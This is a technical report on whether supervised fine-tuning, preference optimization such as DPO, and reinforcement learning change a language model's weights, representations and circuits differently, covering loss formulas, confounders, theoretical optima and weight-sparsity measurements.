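# Do Preference Optimization and Imitation Learning Change a Language Model's Internals Differently?

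## What the training methods do, and what a difference in internal structure would mean

In post-training, developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it further toward the behavior they want, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and learns from a reward that scores them. Any of these methods can teach the same behavior, and researchers disagree about whether the choice of method changes the model's internals in a distinct way.

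Two copies of a model might each refuse 95 out of 100 harmful requests, one after training on written refusals and the other after training on pairs in which a refusal was ranked above a compliant answer. Someone who sent them only those requests could not tell them apart. An engineer who knew the training method might be able to predict more, such as which parts of the network produce the refusals or how much extra training would undo them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) judges the choice among preference losses far less important to performance than the starting model and the data. That is some reason to expect the method to reveal little, but two models that perform equally well may still work differently.

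A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when the model is used. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately.

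### The three losses

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a number, the *loss*. For SFT it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, $y^*$ an example answer, $y^*_t$ its token (word or piece of a word) at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ the tokens before that. This is the loss of pretraining, applied to the answers only. Each step makes the next token of the example more probable. Since probabilities sum to one, something else has to become less probable, but no term in the loss singles out a bad answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed the consequence on a model with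 350 million parameters. They trained it only on the preferred answers of a dialogue dataset, and the log-probability of the rejected answers rose as well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works on the pair. Write $s(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the shift in an answer's log-probability relative to a reference model. Averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, the loss compares the shifts of the two answers:

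$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally a copy of the model that training starts from. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. When training starts, the trained model equals the reference, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

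The gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. Its weight falls in this example from 0.5 to about 0.27, so pairs have less influence once the model separates them well. With a larger $\beta$, the weight falls after a smaller departure from the reference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it would be the same if the preferred answer dropped by 10 and the rejected one by 20. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often do fall. ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, needs no reference model. It adds a weighted term to the SFT loss on the preferred answer, which raises that answer's odds relative to those of the rejected one.

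On-policy RL has no fixed answers at all. In the notation of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, its basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The expression $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the current model generated the answer. The advantage $A(x,y)$ measures how much better that answer scored than other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training therefore makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. GRPO and its predecessor PPO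 also limit how much a single update can raise the training objective by changing a token's probability. Developers often add a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without this penalty.

### Three differences at once

A comparison between an SFT model and an RL model usually varies three things, and always at least two. The first is where the answers come from. Data are *on-policy* when the model being trained generates the answers in its current state, and *off-policy* when people or another model wrote them. An off-policy example can pull the model toward text it would hardly ever produce, whereas on-policy training reweights answers it already gives. The second is whether training makes bad answers less likely,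 and the third is whether it keeps the model close to a reference model.

| Method | Source of the answers | Pushes bad answers down | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | fixed examples | no | no |
| ORPO | fixed pairs | yes | no |
| DPO | usually fixed pairs | yes | yes |
| PPO, GRPO | the current model | yes | optional |

DPO thus shares two properties with RL but usually lacks the third, on-policy data. In the original recipe from Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both answers, so the pairs are on-policy at the first step and gradually become less so. Many developers use pairs that are even less on-policy. Lambert notes that for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the preferred answers came from one Qwen model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one. Online versions of DPO instead sample fresh answers during training.

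It would therefore be a mistake to group preference optimization with RL and contrast both with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues separated two of the three properties on a science question task. They compared four methods: GRPO, a form of RL that trains only on the model's correct answers, SFT, and SimPO, a preference loss that uses fixed pairs and no reference model. They measured how much earlier ability a model lost for a given gain on the task. SimPO came out close to SFT, and RL without wrong answers came out close to GRPO. But the experiment covered one task and measured only behavior, and none of the four runs had a reference model, so it leaves open what the reference in DPO contributes.

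### Four meanings of "different structure"

In the simplest sense, a difference in internal structure means that the two training methods changed different weights. Researchers can check this by subtracting the old checkpoint from the new one and looking at how many weights changed, by how much and in which layers. The number of changed weights can depend on the number format. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL left many stored weights unchanged when they trained in a coarse 16-bit format. When they used 32-bit numbers, this sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

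A claim about *representations* concerns a network's activations, meaning how it encodes its inputs and which inputs it encodes alike. Weights can differ while representations largely agree. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks trained from different random weights, matched their units, and found a shared core of features along with some rare ones that only one network had learned. Representations can also differ while outputs agree. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows this for a network that multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. Replacing these with $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden activations but not the outputs.

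Trained networks can also behave similarly while differing internally. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of small networks with different training histories went through the same final phase of 10,000 updates. Their accuracies ended about a quarter of a percentage point apart on average, but a measure of the difference between their representations stayed well above zero, and they disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions. These cases show that such internal differences are possible, but they provide little evidence of the likely size of the differences between fine-tuned copies of one language model, because those copies start from the same weights.

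"Different structure" can also mean that different components cause the behavior. Researchers test this by removing or altering an attention head or an MLP unit and checking whether the behavior changes. They call the set of components that matter a *circuit*. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* that activity alone is poor evidence of cause, because a unit may fire whenever the behavior occurs but contribute little to it, and a strong pathway may rarely be used. They list five internal changes that could produce the same drop in an unwanted behavior: training may have removed the mechanism, built a competing one, rotated the representation that supports it, steered the model away from the states in which it operates, or weakened the link from those states to the output.

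Finally, the models may behave differently under new conditions, such as unfamiliar prompts, other tasks or further training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), for example, the SFT model with the best score was typically not the one that did best after a later round of RL. People often infer structure from such differences in behavior.

Identical weights give identical behavior, so any difference between two models means that some weight differs. Otherwise, none of these findings guarantees another. A large weight change can affect parts of the network that the task doesn't use. Two models can encode a request in the same way but differ in how strongly that encoding drives a refusal. The same circuit can also have a higher threshold in one model, which shows only on borderline requests. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found only a loose connection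 between internal changes and forgetting. Depending on the metric, the size of the weight change accounted for 34 to 58% of the variation in how much the network forgot, and the change in activations accounted for 52 to 55%. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after training, measured on the new task, accounted for 96%.

### What else varies between training runs

Even a solid internal difference between an SFT model and a DPO model may not come from the loss. These comparisons are often confounded by differences in data source, learning rate, training length, starting model and behavior rate.

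Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call a comparison of SFT and RL "ill-defined" if it doesn't specify where the demonstrations came from. The SFT loss is the same whether a person, a stronger model or the model itself wrote the answers, but the results differ. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on solutions to mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. The model did better on the other kinds of reasoning when the solutions came from an RL-trained version of the same model than when they came from a larger model, although both sets improved its mathematics about equally.

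Learning rate, the size of each update, tends to differ between methods by convention. Lambert cites a typical SFT value of $1\times10^{-5}$ and recalls that DPO caught on only after people discovered that it needed surprisingly low rates. A study that follows the usual recipe for each method therefore also compares learning rates, which can affect the results. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) report two SFT runs that ended about one percentage point apart on a tool-use task, but the run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches kept 9.27 points more of the model's other abilities. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) had reported that low learning rates reduce forgetting only by sacrificing performance on the new task. In the case where that study found the worst forgetting, Joshi and colleagues obtained an SFT run that matched GRPO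 on the task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Batch size may be part of the reason, since smaller batches allow more update steps over the same data.

Training length covers both the number of passes over the data and the number of distinct answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that extra passes kept raising the SFT score even after heavy overtraining, so one can infer little from a good score about how long a model trained. SFT and RL runs also often use different amounts of data. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, RL generated eight answers per prompt, while the ordinary SFT run had one correct answer per prompt. When they gave SFT as many answers as RL had used (about 138,000, including wrong ones), it generalized roughly as well as RL.

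The starting model is easy to overlook. DPO and PPO usually begin from a checkpoint that has already gone through SFT, as they did in the comparisons of Hong and colleagues, so some of the structure in a "DPO model" may come from SFT. The starting model also interacts with the data source. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The paper attributes this to the closer match between models in the Qwen family. That is plausible, but only the Gemma model had already gone through instruction tuning, which may also have contributed.

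Behavior rate, the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows the trained behavior, is the confounder that most directly affects internal evidence. A model that refuses 95% of the time may have a more visible refusal mechanism than one that refuses 60% of the time, regardless of how each was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with models they had deliberately given odd habits, such as a preference for Italian food. For each habit, they trained seven variants by different methods and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants showed the habit about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all of them came within six percentage points of the reference variant. A *behavior-matched comparison* is one like this, in which every model shows the behavior at about the same rate. The two refusing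 models described earlier in this report would also form one.

An experimenter who matches models on behavior rate by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data can no longer hold those two confounders constant. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of models per method under varied settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Neither design isolates the effect of the loss formula. To do that, an experimenter would have to fix the data, the starting model and the training settings and accept whatever behavior rates result, but the models might then behave too differently for a comparison of their internals to mean much.

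## What theory predicts about each training objective

The effect of the loss is easier to isolate in theory than in an experiment. If we assume that training finds the best possible solution, we can derive the trained model's distribution over answers. RL with a KL penalty gives a reweighted version of the reference model's distribution, while SFT gives the distribution that the demonstrations came from, however far it is from the starting model's.

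### The optimum of KL-regularized RL

For a single prompt $x$, KL-regularized RL maximizes the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Writing out the KL divergence as a sum and combining the two terms gives

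$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on this result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

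Because the formula multiplies, an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. For any two other answers,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive two consequences of this equation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the rewards differ, the ratio changes exponentially with the reward gap. With $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two initially equal answers $2.6\times10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A language model gives almost every string a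 tiny probability, so under a weak penalty the optimum may consist mostly of answers that the reference model would practically never produce. An actual RL run can reinforce such an answer only after sampling it.

### SFT has a different target

If the demonstrations come from a distribution $p_D$, the SFT loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(p_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta = p_D$. The starting model does not appear in this expression, so it has no effect on the optimum, although it does affect which answers a short training run will reach.

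RL minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, with the trained model first, and SFT minimizes a KL divergence with the trained model second. A popular explanation of how their results differ is that the first direction makes a model settle on one kind of good answer, while the second makes it cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds when the model is too simple to match its target, as when one fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model reaches its target in either direction. If language models are flexible enough, the two optima differ because the targets differ, and SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ would have the same optimum as RL.

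### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and earn 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1 for A and about 7.39 for B and C. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.6, 2.22 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum of 3.56 gives optimal probabilities of about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. B is still three times as likely as C. The KL divergence from the reference is about 0.39 nats.

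Now suppose that the demonstrator always writes C. The SFT optimum then puts all the probability on C, at a distance of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats, from the reference model. Its expected reward is 1, compared with 0.83 for the RL optimum. But the RL objective also penalizes distance, so the SFT optimum scores −0.15 on it, compared with 0.40 for the untrained reference model and 0.63 for the RL optimum.

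| Training | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| RL, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| RL, $\beta$ close to 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| RL, no penalty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| SFT on C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| SFT on the reference model's own correct answers | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| DPO, C always preferred to A | 0 | any share | the rest | 0.92 to 2.30 |

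The contrast between RL and SFT grows when the demonstrator's answer is rarer under the reference model. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.001 and gave B the probability taken from C, the RL optimum would raise C to about 0.002. SFT on C would still raise it to 1, now at a distance of 6.9 nats from the reference model.

Two other rows complicate the contrast between RL and SFT. Without any KL penalty, every mixture of B and C is equally good, so the result depends on the path training takes. Under the idealized training that *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* analyzes, the model collapses onto the correct option that was most likely at the start, here B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the expected-reward objective itself, and a KL penalty opposes the pressure without removing it. Shenfeld and colleagues,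 however, trained without a penalty and still report that on-policy training favors low-KL solutions. In the other row, SFT on the reference model's own correct answers has the same optimum as RL with a penalty that approaches zero. In this example, at least, the gap between RL and SFT on C comes entirely from the choice of demonstrations.

### What DPO leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the RL optimum by solving its formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. They then assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and fitting the remaining expression to the judges' choices yields the DPO loss. DPO has the same optimum as KL-regularized RL if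 the judges follow this model, the comparisons link all the answers, and training finds the minimum.

Real datasets are far from linking all the answers. Suppose that the data in the three-answer example compare only C with A. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model would pick C 73% of the time, and the DPO loss would then be lowest when C is 1.23 times as likely as A. The RL optimum meets this condition, but so does a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.43, 0.04 and 0.53, because the loss doesn't depend on B. If every judge prefers C, the loss approaches zero as A's probability becomes negligible relative to C's, and B can take any share of the remaining probability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case in which the loss is zero even though the preferred answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2 and that of an answer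 outside the pair has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

B's final probability then depends on the path training takes to one of the equally good solutions. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss raises C's logit, lowers A's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged. With the 73% labels, training would end at probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With unanimous labels, C's probability would approach 1, as it does under SFT on C.

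In the toy model, the preferred answer can only gain probability, but language models behave differently. Yin and colleagues trained three small coding models on 2,500 examples and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer on 500 of them. SFT steadily raised the log-probabilities of the preferred answers. DPO lowered those of every kind of answer they tracked, with the largest drops for rejected answers and their variants, and the freed probability went to whichever output was already most likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers declined during training. The preferred answers' decline must come from something the toy model leaves out, probably that real answers share tokens and weights, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of similar answers.

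In DPO, the reference model sets a baseline for the gap between the two answers in each pair, but the loss has no penalty for changes elsewhere. It also has no explicit signal to promote a good answer that is missing from the data, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out. Papers disagree about how far this lets a model stray from the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that DPO with incomplete data coverage can produce answers that the reference model never would, while online RL cannot, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the model generates. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves, in response, that an answer outside the data keeps zero probability under DPO if the reference model gave it zero. But language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the proof does little to rule out that answers with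 a very small initial probability will become more likely.

### From single prompts to strategies

Unlike the analyses above, which treat each prompt separately, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* analyzes how training on some prompts affects behavior on others. In its mathematical model, a language model first picks a reasoning strategy, such as algebraic reduction or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. For RL, a strategy's score on a new prompt is the sum of that prompt's overlaps with each training prompt on which the strategy is valid. After RL, only the top-scoring strategies keep any probability, in the same proportions as in the base model. For SFT, the sum includes only training prompts whose demonstration used the strategy, and again only the top-scoring strategies keep any probability.

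On a training prompt, this reproduces the three-answer example. If A, B and C are strategies, RL keeps both valid ones, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and SFT on a demonstration of C keeps only C. RL therefore amplifies every valid strategy, while SFT reinforces only the demonstrated ones. On new prompts, however, RL can lose a useful strategy. Suppose that algebra works on all of ten equally relevant training prompts and search works on nine. RL then keeps only algebra, and the model can't solve a new problem that requires search. The theorem thus predicts that RL also causes forgetting when the strategies it favors are wrong for another task.

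The proofs need strong assumptions. Both stages are linear softmax models on top of frozen features, the features of different training prompts are orthogonal (or at least linearly independent), training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and the KL coefficient is positive but shrinks to zero. Frozen features rule out any change in how the model represents a prompt, which is one of the internal changes of interest here. The SFT model also sees one demonstration per prompt, whereas the RL model effectively receives feedback on every strategy. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the amount of information each model receives. Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT generalized about as well as RL when it was trained on as many answers is consistent with this.

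The supporting experiments are suggestive but incomplete. The researchers compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics, sampling 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected if RL concentrates probability on fewer strategies. About 13% of the RL model's responses used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. RL may have only reweighted existing strategies, since 16 samples can easily miss a rare one, or it may have taught the model new ones. The strategy comparison included no SFT model. Elsewhere, the paper reports broader forgetting after SFT than after RL, but the SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times as high.

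### Different routes to the same attention pattern

In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study the course of learning as well as the optimum. One of their tasks is parity, in which the model receives a string of +1s and −1s and must determine whether the number of −1s in a hidden subset is even. A one-layer transformer solves this in stages. If the subset has eight values, the transformer combines them into four intermediate results, then two, then one. To compute each result, it must attend to the correct two earlier values.

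With RL that rewards every intermediate result, the model learns all three stages in a single update. With the paper's main version of SFT, it needs three updates, one per stage. In that version, the model writes its own intermediate results, but the labels come from the correct chain. Until the model gets the first stage right, the labels for the second don't match what it has written, so it learns nothing useful from them. RL avoids this problem because it bases the reward for each stage on the results the model has just produced, even if they are wrong.

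Ordinary SFT instead uses *teacher forcing*, where the model always sees the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. Lyu and colleagues note that SFT with teacher forcing learns all the stages at once, just like their RL. RL can also learn stage by stage if its rewards use the fixed labels. If only the final answer is rewarded, RL gets almost no usable signal on parity, because the information in the gradient shrinks exponentially with input length. Lyu and colleagues conclude that comparisons of RL and SFT should control for the type of feedback and for whether the model continues correct text or its own.

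RL and SFT both end training with nearly the same attention pattern, with half the attention on each of the two relevant positions and none elsewhere. The setup nearly guarantees this, because training can change only the attention scores, fixed masks limit which positions each stage can attend to, and only one pattern solves the task perfectly. The result therefore cannot show whether RL and SFT would lead to different solutions when several are available.

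### The case for treating SFT and DPO as one method

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, dispute that the two objectives differ in kind, arguing that SFT, like DPO, learns a reward that is implicit in the model. They treat imitation as minimizing the divergence between the expert's behavior and the model's, plus a KL penalty toward the base model. This is equivalent to searching over reward functions, where the model for each candidate reward is the optimal one under KL-regularized RL. The solution derived above gives that optimal model, so they can replace the reward with a log-ratio of the model's probabilities to the base model's. If the divergence is total variation, which measures the absolute difference between two distributions, the objective reduces to the ordinary SFT loss plus terms that they treat as constants. On this view, both methods fit a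 reward, SFT to make the demonstrations optimal and DPO to explain the preferences.

Any model that gives every answer some probability is the KL-regularized optimum for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This holds however the model was trained, so it doesn't show that SFT and DPO produce similar models. In the three-answer example, SFT on C amounts to using a reward that is infinitely higher for C than for A or B, while DPO on the pair doesn't constrain the reward for B.

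The derivation also has weak points. It assumes the initial model is already optimal for the initial reward. It also uses a simple formula for total variation that holds only while the reward stays between −½ and ½, and a log-ratio can fall outside that range.

The framework also explains why SFT, unlike DPO, does not keep the model close to the reference model. In SFT, the reference model enters only as a constant, which vanishes from the gradient. Wang, Cheng and colleagues recommend a lower SFT learning rate to compensate. When they cut it from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$ on a Mistral model and then ran DPO as before, the win rate on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. They also tried alternating between SFT and DPO. Every SFT phase that followed a DPO phase undid much of the DPO phase's gain, in one case cutting the win rate from 11.9% to 4.8%. They conclude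 that the two objectives conflict in their setting, although the SFT and DPO phases also used different data.

### The same outputs from different internals

Nearly all of this theory concerns the probabilities of answers. The Three-Gate account is an exception because it concerns the weights, so it belongs with the measurements of weight changes. Even a perfect prediction of the outputs would not determine the internals. In the three-answer example, a network can reach the RL optimum either by lowering A's logit by 2 or by raising the logits of B and C by 2 each. Both changes produce the same probabilities, but in the first case the network has learned to suppress a wrong answer, and in the second it has learned to promote two right ones.

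*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a model's outputs determine its representations. Its model class includes language models that predict one token at a time. It treats each model as a function that turns the text so far into a vector, plus a set of vectors, one for each possible next token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then the text vectors of one are a linear transformation of the other's. This result applies only to the final representation and does not constrain the layers that compute it.

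The constraint also no longer holds when the match is close but not exact. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models by shuffling which token gets which vector and then lengthening all the token vectors. As the vectors grow, both models become nearly certain of the same next token and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, yet no linear transformation relates their text vectors. This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training produces them. The same paper reports image classifiers that performed similarly with quite different representations, although wider networks tended to have more similar ones.

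A model may not have a unique circuit to compare with another model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to test every candidate explanation of how they compute a Boolean function. Several circuits could reproduce a single network's behavior, and several algorithms fitted the network. A researcher who finds one circuit in an SFT model and another in a DPO model therefore has to check that the same search would not have found both circuits in either model.

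## Measurements of which weights change

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's gives a single result, whereas two circuit searches on the same model can return different answers. Researchers who did this subtraction found that SFT changes most of a model's weights and RL changes a minority, with DPO usually close to RL. Much of this gap depends on how computers store weights and on the size of the training steps.

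### Sparse changes after RL, dense changes after SFT

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released checkpoints from before and after training. They measured *update sparsity*, the share of weights left unchanged, and counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. Across ten models and seven algorithms, 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, except in one ORPO model, listed in an appendix, where the share was 53.2%. After SFT, only 6 to 15% of the weights were unchanged in the three models they checked.

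The paper calls all seven algorithms RL, but four of them (DPO, ORPO, KTO and SimPO) are preference losses. In Tülu 3, an openly documented model, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

RL changed a similar share of entries in nearly every weight matrix throughout the model's layers, except for the layer-normalization weights, which hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum, so they could not be written as a combination of a few row patterns. This is not very surprising, because an update that changes even a tenth of a matrix's entries, at scattered positions, will almost always have full rank.

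Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether separate runs change the same weights. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected if the positions were random. A DPO model and a model trained with PRIME, an online RL method, also overlapped more than expected by chance, although they differed in seed, data and algorithm. Of the weights that changed in one, 59% also changed in the other, compared with 23% expected by chance.

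They also repeated the DPO and PRIME training, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well on average as the originals, and 94.0% of the DPO model's weights and 90.5% of the PRIME model's matched those from the first run. With a looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$, all the weights matched, which they take as evidence that each new model is nearly identical to the original. But that tolerance is generous, because at their learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in one direction to move that far.

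The proposed explanation is that the sparsity comes from the data source and not from the loss. On this account, RL changes few weights because it trains on answers the model was already likely to give. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%. The type of data mattered much more. SFT on a Qwen model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

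That comparison supports the account, but it relies partly on models that different groups trained with different settings, including very different learning rates. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists peak rates from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ for the SFT models in the main comparison, whereas a PPO model used $1\times10^{-6}$ and the PRIME model used $5\times10^{-7}$. The PRIME run started from an SFT model trained at a rate 40 times as high.

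### Where the changes fall

A fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ treats weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although bf16 stores them as different numbers. In the appendix of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, tightening the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ lowers the share of the PPO model's weights counted as unchanged from 80.8% to 52.5%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoided this problem by counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits were identical. They still found a large gap between SFT, which left 0.6 to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and RL, which left 36 to 92% unchanged.

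| Model line | Unchanged after SFT | Unchanged after RL or DPO | Start of the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 6.8% | 81.4% (DPO) | SFT model |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 2.8% | 36.3–53.8% | SFT model |
| Klear-Reasoner, 8B | 0.6% | 69.5% | SFT model |
| UniReason-Qwen3, 14B | 18.8% | 68.3% | base model |

The first row uses the fixed tolerance, and the other rows use the stricter test. The 14B row is the most informative because both runs started from the same base model and reached similar mathematics performance. The lowest figures in the 1.5B row, 36.3% and 38.4%, are for two versions of a model that had unusually long RL training, which suggests that sparsity declines as training continues.

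Five RL runs that started from the same 1.5B model changed many of the same weights, even though they used different data and algorithms. Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of runs in one layer, dividing the number of weights both runs changed by the number either changed. The average was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

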